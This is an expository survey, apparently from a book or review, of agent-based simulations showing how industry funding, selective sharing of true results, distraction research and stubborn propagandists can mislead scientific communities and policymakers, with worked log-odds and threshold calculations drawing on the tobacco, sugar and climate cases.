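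Drug companies looking for academic partners approached people like Morganroth and Winkle. The companies convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive, and another argued that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present. During the early 1980s, arrhythmia suppression became the standard measure, even among researchers without industry money.

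When Winkle later identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts rather than try to change Winkle's mind. Researchers whose views still suited the companies kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended much the same methods before and after working with industry, and that many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. They accept that there were conflicts of interest but do not think these were the main cause.

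### How funding multiplies a method

In Holman and Bruner's simulation, money cannot change anyone's judgement, because the agents' beliefs and choices do not depend on whether they are funded. The 20 researchers choose between giving a drug (action A), which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it (action B), which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher has a method that fixes the success rates her own tests will show, making each action look somewhat better or worse than it is. She never questions this method. The model draws these rates from bell curves centred on the true values, so the methods are not biased in either direction overall.

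Suppose the rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and industry funds anyone whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48% of the time. About 27% of researchers would qualify, or roughly five of the 20. From there, the process feeds itself:

1. Funding lets these five run more trials in every round. Their results are honest, but they now make up more of the evidence that everyone sees.
2. From time to time a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer learns her method from an existing researcher, and the more trials someone runs, the more likely she is to be the teacher.
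3. Newcomers who learn a favourable method qualify for industry funding too, run more trials, and become more likely to train the next newcomer.

Researchers in the simulations start with 50 to 100 trials per round, so 75 is typical. Without industry money, the five would run 25% of the trials and train about 25% of newcomers, and their share would not tend to grow. If industry pays for 100 extra trials for each of them, they run 875 of the community's 2,000 trials and train about 44% of newcomers. Once ten researchers use such methods, they train about 70% of newcomers.

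Holman and Bruner found that even small amounts of funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better action, and that more funding reduced the chance further. Industry had this effect only if researchers' methods differed, because if everyone used the same accurate method, nobody's results would favour the drug and industry would have no one to select. When methods differed enough, many communities ended up performing the worse action even without industry, because some researchers' methods made the worse action look better and newcomers copied them.

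The funder in this model knows exactly how favourable each researcher's method is, which no company could know in advance. This unrealistic assumption probably doesn't invalidate the model, because a company can fund several researchers and keep funding those whose results it likes, much as the drug companies did with Winkle.

It is less clear how much of the arrhythmia disaster industrial selection explains. In the model, a researcher's method has no effect on how many trials she can run. But measuring arrhythmias was so much faster and cheaper than counting deaths that the method might have spread without industry funding, because researchers who used it could publish more. If so, industry money sped up a change that was already likely. Every step of the process occurred in the historical case, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without the funding.

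### Why independent funding can make matters worse

An obvious response is to have a public agency fund research as well. Holman and Bruner simulated an agency that supports any researcher who runs at least 75 trials per round. If the agency counts trials that industry paid for, it reinforces industry's choices. Researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials, so half of those without industry money reach the agency's threshold. If industry pays for 20 more trials for each researcher it funds, 90% of those researchers reach it.

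If the agency also pays for 100 extra trials per grant, the five researchers with favourable methods would on average run the following shares of the community's trials.

| Who provides funding | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% |
| Industry | 30% |
| Industry and an agency that counts industry-funded trials | 33% |
| Industry and an agency that ignores them | 28% |

In the simulations, a funding agency that rewarded total output made the community less reliable, while one that ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants made it significantly more reliable. Many of the industry-funded arrhythmia researchers also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Holman and Bruner expect resistance to a policy of disregarding some of an applicant's work, and the policy does seem unfair to researchers who have done nothing wrong.

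The policy also requires the agency to know who has industry funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 13% declared a competing interest, and among papers that explicitly declared none, 42% had such a tie. An agency that relied on these declarations would miss most of the funding it is meant to discount.

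Some of their other findings fit industrial selection well. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to industry, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, and so did about a third of the academic editors. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. But industrial selection requires companies to choose people for their existing approach and then make them more prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot say whether companies help to make researchers prominent or seek out those who already are, or whether they choose people who already study convenient topics or lead them to do so.

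### When agents exchange arguments

Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, argues that bandit models oversimplify both the questions scientists investigate and the arguments they exchange. Schöppl also finds the agents' choices hard to justify outside fields such as drug testing. A doctor has a reason to give only the treatment she thinks best, but a geologist has no similar reason to study only the theory she favours.

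Schöppl therefore used NormAN, a framework introduced in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*. A NormAN model has a world, a set of agents and a social network. The world is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with a probability for each dependence. In a standard medical example, the question is whether a patient has lung cancer. Smoking makes cancer more likely, and either cancer or tuberculosis can cause an abnormal X-ray. The program sets whether the patient has cancer, then generates the other facts according to the resulting probabilities. Most facts will point towards the right answer, but some may mislead, as when a patient with cancer breathes normally.

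The agents know the diagram and its probabilities. They discover facts, pass them to their neighbours as arguments, and use Bayes' rule to work out what all the facts they know imply. Hearing a fact again doesn't change their beliefs, so they avoid the double counting that affects Laputa's agents. They can also take into account how one fact changes what another implies. If the patient has tuberculosis, an abnormal X-ray is weaker evidence of cancer, because the tuberculosis could explain it.

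This lets industry mislead people with true statements. Freeborn and O'Connor's *Industrial Distraction* (2025) describes how companies fund accurate, often high-quality research that draws attention to other causes of a problem. In Schöppl's framework, an agent who wanted to hide the patient's cancer could truthfully point to tuberculosis.

Schöppl's experiments used an artificial world with nine possible pieces of evidence, three of which are uninformative about the answer on their own. Thirty agents each had about two neighbours, and each could discover at most one fact for herself. In every round, each agent could share one randomly chosen fact she knew. Schöppl then replaced a quarter of the agents with industry agents of one of two types. Obfuscating agents investigate and share the facts they expect to be least informative. Misleading agents have immediate access to every fact that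 points to the wrong answer, and share only those.

Schöppl measured error as the typical distance between an agent's belief and the belief that all nine facts would justify, and polarisation as the typical distance between an agent's belief and the community's average. The table shows averages from 100 runs of 100 rounds each.

| Industry agents | Error | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts at about a third and mostly disappears by round 60 to 70 | Declines steadily |
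| Obfuscating | Higher from about round 10, and never quite disappears | Higher from about round 10, and never quite disappears |
| Misleading | About double between rounds 10 and 50, and proportionally worse after that | Starts at more than double and stays higher |

Obfuscating agents do harm by crowding out useful facts. Each agent shares only one fact at a time and has few neighbours, so an agent who keeps repeating something uninformative can stop a useful fact from spreading. *Flooding the Zone* uses simulations to study the same tactic in online debate, where people deliberately fill the discussion with irrelevant material. Misleading agents have a larger effect than obfuscating ones because their facts spread before honest agents have found the rest. In one run, the correct answer was yes, but two of the nine facts pointed to no. Those two facts quickly dominated the discussion and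 nearly everyone came to believe the wrong answer, so error was high while polarisation was low.

These averages include the industry agents' own beliefs, so the doubling of error overstates how far the honest agents were misled. Misleading agents start with only misleading facts, which probably explains why polarisation is so high before anyone has spoken. But about 20% of the runs happened to contain no misleading facts, so the agents who were supposed to share them had none to share. The effect in the other runs must have been larger than the average.

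Schöppl calls this set-up a best case for the pursuit of truth. The honest agents reason perfectly and know how every fact bears on the question. Industry agents never falsify anything and, unlike in Holman and Bruner's simulation, funding does not make them more prominent over time. Most importantly, there are only nine facts to find. A misleading agent cannot produce new misleading results, and the community needs each fact she shares anyway, so in the long run she helps it learn all nine. But in a bandit problem, a biased agent can supply new results forever. Whether industry delays the community in finding the truth or permanently prevents it therefore depends largely on whether the evidence can run out.

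Even a delay can help industry, because companies often need only to postpone a regulation. A government that consulted Schöppl's scientists in round 30 would get worse advice than in round 100. But Schöppl goes too far in saying that the results can only be too optimistic. A quarter of the community works for industry, and most agents have so few neighbours that one unhelpful colleague can cut them off from a useful fact. With fewer industry agents or more links, the honest agents might do considerably better.

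## The view that true but selected results can mislead the public

Holman and Bruner's biased agent does harm by changing what researchers believe. A company that only wants to delay regulation may not need to influence researchers. Weatherall and colleagues argue that it can mislead policymakers without lying, by passing them some of the researchers' genuine results. In their model, the researchers reach the truth while policymakers become nearly certain of the opposite.

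### The tobacco strategy

The history behind the model comes from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway draw on tobacco company documents that emerged from lawsuits in the 1990s. Two surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, but the public started paying attention in the early 1950s. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which then had the largest circulation in the world, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and newspapers across the United States covered the finding.

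The heads of six large American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and in December 1953 they agreed to use scientific research to counter the evidence that smoking was harmful. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little. Although the industry's own researchers had already linked smoking to various health risks, the committee spent most of its effort finding, funding and promoting research that cast doubt on the link. Also in 1954, it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others.

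Some of these methods may be older than the committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the sugar industry founded its own research body in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director. Other industries have since used similar methods. *The science of spin* compares campaigns by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and a group that includes the Marshall Institute. It lists misrepresenting data, for example by cherry-picking, among the strategies of all five.

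Weatherall and colleagues divide the tobacco strategy into two parts. In selective sharing, the industry promotes independent research that suits it. In biased production, it pays for research itself and publishes only the results it likes. Historians can document both practices but cannot easily tell how much difference they made. Smoking was part of everyday culture, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians, so policy might have changed slowly anyway. In a simulation, a modeller can remove the propagandist and see what changes.

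### One propagandist and only real results

The scientists are honest learners in the one-number version of the bandit model, arranged in a cycle or a complete network. Weatherall and colleagues add policymakers, who learn from scientists' results but run no tests and influence nobody. Each policymaker starts sceptical, with a credence in B between 0 and 0.5. She consults c of the N scientists and revises her credence by Bayes' rule.

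The propagandist sees every scientist's results and talks to every policymaker. In each round he passes on only the tests in which B succeeded less than half the time. He doesn't invent or alter any result, and he never speaks to the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the size of each test from 1 to 1,000 trials, and B's success rate from 51% to 70%, with 1,000 runs per setting. They kept only the runs in which the scientists reached a correct consensus, discarding at most a tenth. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists'. When a propagandist was added, the policymakers in many settings ended up almost sure that A was better, even though every scientist's credence that B was better exceeded 0.99.

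True but selected results can mislead because honest research on a hard question produces mixed results. Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times, and B succeeds 55% of the time. In a typical round, about ten scientists get results that favour B, five get ties and five get spurious results that count against B. A policymaker who consults five of the scientists gets a small but fair sample of these results. The propagandist then gives her all five spurious results.

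### The contest in log-odds

Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war between science and industry. One can calculate from the model who is winning. Under Bayes' rule every success multiplies a policymaker's odds by the same factor and every failure divides them by it, so it is convenient to work with the logarithm of the odds, where these steps simply add up. If B's success rate is either 55% or 45%,

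change in log-odds = 0.2 × (successes − failures)

An average test of ten trials has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist whom the policymaker consults gives her one net success per round. About 26% of tests are spurious, and these have three more failures than successes on average. Each scientist in the community therefore supplies the propagandist with about 0.79 net failures per round, and 20 scientists supply 15.8. The average balance for the policymaker is

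net successes per round = c − 15.8

She has to consult at least 16 of the 20 scientists for their evidence to outweigh the propagandist's on average. If she consults only five, she sees an average of 10.8 more failures than successes per round, which divides her odds by about nine. Starting from 0.25, her credence falls to about 0.04 after one average round and below 0.005 after two. Without the propagandist, the same five scientists would raise it to 0.87 after three rounds.

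Which way the contest moves her beliefs does not depend on what she currently believes. It also does not depend on how many scientists are testing B, as long as the ones she consults are typical. If only half of the scientists are testing B, both sides have half as much material and her beliefs move half as fast. The same calculation for other settings shows that the direction does depend on how hard the question is and how large the tests are.

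| B's success rate | Trials per test | Spurious tests | Scientists she must consult, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 41% | more than 20 |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 1 |

With 100 trials per test, the exact break-even point is about 1.6 scientists. A spurious test of this size is about twice as convincing as one of ten trials but half as common, so the propagandist has roughly as much material as before. However, each scientist a policymaker consults now gives her ten net successes instead of one. In the simulations too, policymakers did better when B's advantage was larger, tests were larger and they consulted more scientists. Weatherall and colleagues think medicine is especially vulnerable to this kind of propaganda, because human bodies vary so much that studies of them often conflict.

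A larger scientific community can be easier to misrepresent. Suppose a policymaker has time to consult only ten scientists. If the community has ten scientists, she gains about two net successes per round, but she loses about six if it has 20 and about 30 if it has 50. The additional scientists produce good evidence on the whole, but she never sees most of it, while the propagandist reads all of it and picks out the failures to show her. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) gives a formula for a related problem, in which a new method is no better than the old one and a reporter may choose which one of N results to publish. The chance that at least one result looks statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 64% for 20 results and over 99% for 100.

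### Three years of temperatures or thirty

Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, built a similar model using real global temperature records from 1950 to 2017. All their agents start with a credence of 1% that the climate is changing. Each year, the simulated scientists calculate the warming trend over a long period, typically 15 or 30 years, while the contrarians calculate it over three years. Both groups report to 1,000 members of the public, who never look at the data themselves.

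A three-year temperature trend is like a very small study. From 1989 onwards, anyone who looked at enough years could find a statistically significant warming trend, but short trends fluctuated widely and were sometimes negative. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' simulations, contrarians who joined the scientific discussion delayed the scientists' consensus without preventing it, while the public remained undecided. But besides selecting true data, the contrarians usually interpreted whatever trend they found as weaker evidence of warming than it was, so the simulations do not isolate the effect of the selection.

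### When a long debate harms the public

How long the scientists take to agree also affects the results, because Weatherall and colleagues measure policymakers' beliefs when the scientists reach consensus. Each extra round of debate moves policymakers further from the truth if the propagandist influences them more than the scientists do, and closer to it if the scientists have more influence. When B succeeded 70% of the time and each test had 20 trials, policymakers did better if the scientists formed a cycle, in which they agree slowly. When B succeeded 55% of the time and each test had five trials, policymakers did better if the scientists formed a complete network, in which they agree quickly.

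This creates a conflict with the Zollman effect. A community that takes its time is more likely to answer a hard question correctly, but hard questions also give a propagandist the most material. Speed matters less if scientists keep publishing tests of B after they agree, since policymakers would then eventually become sure of whichever side was winning.

### Why many tiny studies mislead best

In biased production, the propagandist pays for tests of B himself. He runs them exactly as an honest scientist would but publishes only the spurious results. Weatherall and colleagues note that withholding some results is common and that people do not always consider it particularly unethical. The more tests he can afford, the more policymakers he misleads. Adding honest scientists now only helps the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer relies on their results.

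The propagandist also has to decide how to divide up his trials. Suppose he can run 50 per round, B succeeds 55% of the time, and a policymaker consults all ten scientists in the community, each of whom runs ten trials. The scientists give her ten net successes per round on average. The table shows how much of this the propagandist can offset on average, calculated as before.

| How he divides 50 trials | Net failures he publishes per round |
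|---|---|
| 50 studies of 1 trial | 22.5 |
| 25 studies of 2 | 10.1 |
| 10 studies of 5 | 7.1 |
| 5 studies of 10 | 4.0 |
| 1 study of 50 | 1.0 |

If each study is a single trial, the propagandist can discard every success and publish every failure. In a study of 50 trials, he has to report the successes and failures together, and about four times in five he has nothing he wants to publish. In the simulations, too, his best strategy was always to use the smallest studies possible, which in practice means the smallest that people will take seriously.

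Selective sharing is often a better strategy for a company than biased production. With 20 scientists running ten-trial tests, it yields 15.8 net failures per round, and the company only has to read the literature. To match that through biased production with tests of the same size, the company would have to run as many trials as the whole scientific community. People might also dismiss the results because of who paid for them.

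Small independent studies help the propagandist for the same reason that small industry studies do. Ten scientists who split 100 trials equally supply him with 7.9 net failures per round, compared with only 2.0 when two scientists split them. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. They also want universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, since such rewards encourage small studies.

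### The journalist who reports both sides

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the doctrine to insist that broadcasters cover research that suited the industry.

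Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source. In each round the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If a round has no result favouring one side, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but usually much more slowly than when the journalist reported two random results or all of them. Reporting one result for each side never led to better beliefs than either alternative.

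Policymakers who see one result for B and one against it still make progress, because results for B are slightly stronger on average than results against it. With ten trials and B succeeding 55% of the time, a favourable result has about 3.6 more successes than failures, and an unfavourable one has about 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair adds only about half a net success on average, while two random results add two. By this calculation, a policymaker whose credence in B starts at 0.25 would need about 54 rounds of fair reporting to reach 0.99, compared with about 14 rounds of random reporting, or two rounds if she saw the results of all 20 scientists.

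Fairness can help if the alternative is sensational reporting. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall 2023) models readers who try to learn how large some kind of event usually is, such as how severe hurricane seasons are. Events are measured on a scale where zero is what society regards as normal. Fair journalists match each report of an event above zero with a report of one below. Others exaggerate, or report only extreme events. Readers' estimates generally end up near the average of what they read.

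Suppose hurricane seasons have become more severe, so that the true average severity is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The model's definitions imply that fair reporting would lead readers to estimate an average of about 0.4, because it gives mild seasons too much attention. Journalists who doubled every figure would lead readers to an estimate of 2. Journalists who combined doubling with fair reporting would lead them to about 0.8, which is closer to the truth than the result of either practice alone. However, their readers would think that seasons vary much more than they do.

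In this model, an outdated idea of what is normal can sustain itself, because it determines which reports count as balanced. Mohseni and colleagues also found that balanced reporting can polarise readers who tend to ignore reports far from what they expect, presumably because it offers readers at both ends something that fits what they already believe.

### Counting the same result twice

An obvious objection to the model of selective sharing is that policymakers count some evidence twice. If a policymaker consults a scientist who gets a spurious result, she hears about it from both the scientist and the propagandist, and treats the two reports as separate tests. When each test had only five trials, this double counting could mislead even a policymaker who consulted every scientist and so saw all the results.

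Weatherall and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they repeated the simulations without this assumption, the results were similar in kind, but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policymakers who consulted many scientists.

The propagandist has less influence if a policymaker ignores repeated results. If she consults c of the 20 scientists, the propagandist can add only the spurious results of the other 20 − c. With ten-trial tests and B succeeding 55% of the time, she then needs to consult nine scientists instead of 16. With five-trial tests, she needs to consult 12. If she consults all 20, the propagandist cannot tell her anything new. The objection therefore reduces the size of the effect but does not eliminate it, because few policymakers consult even half of the researchers in a field.

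### When policymakers allow for selection

Weatherall and colleagues write that the strategy works even when policymakers update rationally on all the evidence available to them, but this is true only in a limited sense. Their policymakers treat the propagandist's results as if he had chosen them at random, and overlook the evidence that he never reports a success. Even if A were better, only about half of all ten-trial tests would favour it, so an honest reporter would produce ten such results in a row only about once in a thousand times.

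A policymaker who knows how a propagandist selects results can learn a lot from the ones he leaves out. Suppose she knows that 20 scientists tested B and that he passes on every result that favours A. He shows her about five, so she can infer that the other 15 or so were ties or favoured B. A tie or a result favouring B has a 74% chance of occurring if B is better and a 50% chance if it is worse. Each missing result is therefore as strong evidence for B as about two net successes. Together, the missing results outweigh the failures he reports, and she gains evidence equivalent to 13.5 net successes per round from the propagandist alone. This is two-thirds of what she would learn by reading all 20 results.

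To do this, she needs to know how many tests there were. Five typical spurious results are evidence for B if they come from 20 tests, but for A if they come from ten. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, found that the amount of data behind a selection matters in general. Gao's sender has a large set of data and can drop observations but cannot invent any. If the receiver knows how much data the sender started with, every attempt to mislead her fails. If she does not know, a sender with plenty of data can drop unwelcome observations until what remains looks like a smaller and more favourable set. This hurts honest senders with little data, because the receiver cannot tell them apart from senders who have dropped observations. A public register of every test, made before the results are known, would give policymakers the number of tests.

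A selective source can leave people less well informed even when they know it is selective. Haghtalab and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, study a sender who can pass on only one of many true signals. If she wants to influence the receiver, she picks one of the most extreme, although she very probably has another that would reveal the truth almost perfectly. The receiver can still learn from the extreme signal, but less precisely. He can therefore have good reason to prefer sources who share his aims, in some cases even a poorly informed ally over an expert with different aims.

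Suspicion can also lead people to reject good advice. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), one party proposes a policy and another, who is often unable to judge it, must accept or reject it. In the main example, the proposer chooses among eight policies, and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. He proposes a policy that benefits them both in about 84% of cases, but she accepts only 34% of his proposals because he might have picked one that benefits him at her expense. The example concerns proposals rather than test results, but a policymaker who dismissed all commercially sponsored research would similarly risk rejecting sound evidence.

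Real people vary in how well they allow for selection. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites an experiment by Enke in which most participants either ignored selection completely or allowed for it fully. The policymakers in the model of selective sharing resemble the participants who ignored selection. The model probably describes part of the public fairly well, but it describes a regulator less well when the regulator's staff know who is sending them studies and why.

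### Accurate research about something else

A company can also draw attention away from its product without hiding any results about it. Freeborn and O'Connor call this industrial distraction. Coca-Cola, for example, funded and publicised research on how exercise affects weight, partly through the Global Energy Balance Network. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the campaign in 2017 but did not accuse anyone of fraud or bad research. The tobacco industry promoted the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry paid for research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups paid for research on sugar and heart disease.

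Like Schöppl, Freeborn and O'Connor model this with a Bayesian network in which two independent causes can produce the same outcome. In their example, obesity has a 10% chance of rising if neither sugary drinks nor inactivity is causing it, an 80% chance if one of them is, and a 90% chance if both are. The learner begins with a credence of 0.6 that sugary drinks are a cause and 0.4 that inactivity is.

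| What the learner has found out | Credence that sugary drinks are a cause |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 |
| Obesity is rising | 0.77 |
| Obesity is rising, and inactivity is a cause | 0.63 |

Once inactivity explains part of the rise, the learner has less reason to blame sugary drinks. Freeborn and O'Connor get a stronger result in another version, where the learner comes to think inactivity is a more powerful cause than she had assumed. Her estimate of the chance that sugary drinks alone would produce the rise then falls from 80% to 50%. But this result depends on keeping nearly all her other beliefs fixed, so the whole adjustment has to be made to this one estimate.

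In the first version, however sure the learner becomes that inactivity is a cause, her credence about sugary drinks never falls below the 0.60 she started with, because the drinks still make a rise in obesity more likely. Distraction can only cancel much of what she learned from the rise. If inactivity really is a cause, 0.63 is the correct credence about the drinks given what she knows, so it is not obvious that anyone has misled her.

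Freeborn and O'Connor reply that people hear too much about the distracting causes and too little about the industrial one, and that companies choose causes the public has not been thinking about. This seems right, but it means the harm comes from people not receiving the evidence about sugary drinks. A learner who also gets that evidence, like a policymaker who consults enough scientists, is unlikely to be misled by accurate research on exercise.

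Companies can distract people from the benefits of a policy as well as from the causes of a problem. Groups with oil and gas funding have publicised the harm that wind turbines do to birds, although fossil fuels harm birds much more. Suppose someone thinks that a wind project has an 80% chance of reducing the effects of global warming and a 50% chance of harming birds, and gives the two outcomes equal weight. The project is then worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to her. If accurate reports raise the chance of harm to 90%, its value falls to −0.1 and she opposes it, though she has not changed her mind about the climate. A third kind of distraction, in which companies promote a remedy for the harm, usually requires false claims, such as the claim that filters make cigarettes safe.

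Some evidence suggests that distraction works on real people. In a 2022 study led by researchers at the public health consortium SPECTRUM, participants saw real statements in which makers of harmful products pointed to other causes of the harm. The researchers concluded that such arguments make people less certain of the risks. *Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* reports that organisations with alcohol industry funding use the same approach, emphasising other risk factors that women cannot change.

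As a remedy, Freeborn and O'Connor suggest requiring companies to provide context. Coca-Cola could then publicise research on inactivity only if it also mentioned the link between its drinks and diabetes. They compare this to the balance that journalists aim for, but the rule differs from the approach of the fair journalist, who performed badly. That journalist gave equal time to two answers to the same question, one of which was wrong, while the rule would make the company include a true cause it had left out.

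## How few propagandists are enough?

In some models, one propagandist is enough. A single biased researcher in Holman and Bruner's model kept her honest colleagues from ever agreeing permanently on the better action, and one propagandist who shared evidence selectively in Weatherall and colleagues' model left policymakers almost certain of a falsehood. In other models, a fifth of the community can oppose the truth and only delay its acceptance. The results differ mainly because honest agents keep getting their own evidence in some models but not in others, and because they give propagandists different amounts of attention.

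### When people only average opinions

In the averaging model, which modellers often name after Morris DeGroot, no evidence arrives after the start. Suppose the community includes one stubborn agent, who influences others but never changes his own stated opinion. Each honest agent gives him 1% of the weight in her average and divides the other 99% among the honest agents, herself included. If the honest agents start out agreeing with one another, the gap between their opinion and his shrinks as follows:

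gap after t rounds = 0.99^t × gap at the start

The gap between the honest agents' shared opinion and the propagandists' position halves about every 69 rounds, and after 460 rounds only 1% of it is left. The formula doesn't depend on group size, so a million honest agents hold out no longer than ten. If the honest agents start with different opinions, the largest gap shrinks at least as fast.

Group size doesn't matter here because everyone listens to the propagandist. If only one honest agent in 100 listens to him, and the honest agents weight one another equally, the group takes about 6,900 rounds to move halfway to his position. It still converges on his position eventually, because nothing pulls it back.

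In *Resistance of communities against disinformation*, Rajabi, Talebzadehhosseini and Garibay (2020) simulated this situation with 100 agents, including four "conspirators". The truth was 1, and the conspirators always said 0. The other 96 started with random opinions between 0 and 2, which averaged about 1. When two of them talked, both adopted the average of their opinions, and when one of them talked to a conspirator, she moved halfway to 0. The average opinion always fell to 0, so the simulations could only measure how long this took. A single conspirator would have produced the same result more slowly, so the 4% share is not a threshold.

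### When evidence pulls back

Now suppose that each honest agent also gives some weight, α, to fresh evidence that points to the truth, T. (This α has nothing to do with the beta distribution.) The stubborn agent pulls her towards his own position, S, with weight w. In each round,

new opinion = (1 − α − w) × old opinion + αT + wS

Opinion stops moving when the two pulls balance, at

(αT + wS) / (α + w)

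With α = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the group settles about 91% of the way from S to T. The stubborn agent keeps the group slightly wrong forever but can't move it any further from the truth.

| Weight on evidence (α) | Weight on the stubborn agent (w) | How far opinion settles from S towards T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |

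Only the ratio of the two weights affects where opinion settles. Halving both slows the approach but doesn't change the final opinion. Ten stubborn agents with a weight of 1% each have the same effect as one with 10%, and recruiting more honest agents helps only if they take attention away from the stubborn ones. If everyone divides her attention equally, w is roughly proportional to the propagandists' share of the community, so their percentage indicates how much influence they have.

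The error grows smoothly with w, so this model has no tipping point. Any threshold depends on how much error counts as too much. Opinion stays closer to T than to S if w is below α, and at least 90% of the way from S to T if w is below α/9.

The calculation also assumes that evidence keeps arriving. In a bandit problem, α falls to zero for an agent who gives up B and has no neighbour testing it. A propagandist who can get an agent and its neighbours to give up B only has to outweigh the evidence until they do.

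### How loudly a conspirator can claim to be sure

*Public and private beliefs under disinformation in social networks* (Riazi and Livan, 2023) simulates conspirators among agents who receive evidence in every round. The agents have to find the one true hypothesis out of four. Each agent uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on a private signal, tells her neighbours the result, and then averages what she hears on a logarithmic scale. The conspirators always claim to be almost certain of the same false hypothesis.

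In a complete network of 100 agents, one conspirator was enough to prevent full agreement on the truth. The average credence in the truth fell steadily as conspirators were added, with no threshold below which they were harmless. In communities of 300 with one conspirator, most honest agents stayed at or near certainty of the truth. With 25 conspirators, honest agents' credences in the truth ranged from about 10% to almost 80%, and with 50, most were very low.

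A simpler version with two hypotheses shows what determines the break-even point. Suppose an average round of evidence adds e to an honest agent's log-odds for the truth, while each conspirator states log-odds of K against it. If everyone gives all members equal weight, the honest agents favour the truth on average as long as

conspirators' share of the community < e / (e + K)

The table applies this to agents who each run one test of B per round, where B succeeds 55% of the time.

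| Trials per test | Conspirators claim to be 90% sure | Conspirators claim to be 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 3% |
| 100 | 48% | 22% |

The same model therefore gives thresholds from 3% to almost 50%. Exaggeration helps the conspirators because these listeners never consider whether anyone could justify such certainty.

Riazi and Livan also report a peak when conspirators make up 10–15% of the community, but in the gap between what an honest agent tells others after seeing her own signal and what she believes after hearing from them, which they compare to cognitive dissonance. The gap is small when there are few conspirators, because both beliefs are close to the truth, and small again when there are many, because both are far from it. Raising the share of conspirators above 15% therefore still misleads honest agents more, even though the gap shrinks.

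When Riazi and Livan added "debunkers", who always declared the truth, beliefs recovered, but their distribution shifted substantially only when debunkers outnumbered conspirators.

### Number and reach

Lewandowsky and colleagues varied the number of propagandists separately from how often people heard from them. In their climate simulations, contrarians made up 3%, 10% or 20% of the 1,000 agents who discussed the temperature record. These contrarians sent either the same percentage of the messages, twice that percentage, or half of all messages. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations 100 times.

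The scientists became virtually certain of climate change in all nine cases. Contrarians delayed them in every case except the one where 3% of the agents sent 3% of the messages. The public also came to accept climate change when contrarians made up 20% of the speakers and sent 20% of the messages. When contrarians sent half of the messages, the public was still unconvinced in 2017. The result was the same with 30 contrarians as with 200, because the public responds only to the mix of messages it receives.

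Even a half share is not a firm threshold. The contrarians' bias roughly cancelled out the warming trend, so their messages were close to neutral on average and did harm mainly by displacing scientists' messages. The public would probably have accepted that the climate was warming if the simulation had continued. The simulated public also lagged far behind real Americans, about 70% of whom thought that global warming was happening. But the model is realistic in separating the number of contrarians from their reach. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite estimates that at most 3% of practising climate scientists are contrarians, while 17% of media articles on climate change in 2011–2012 cited contrarians.

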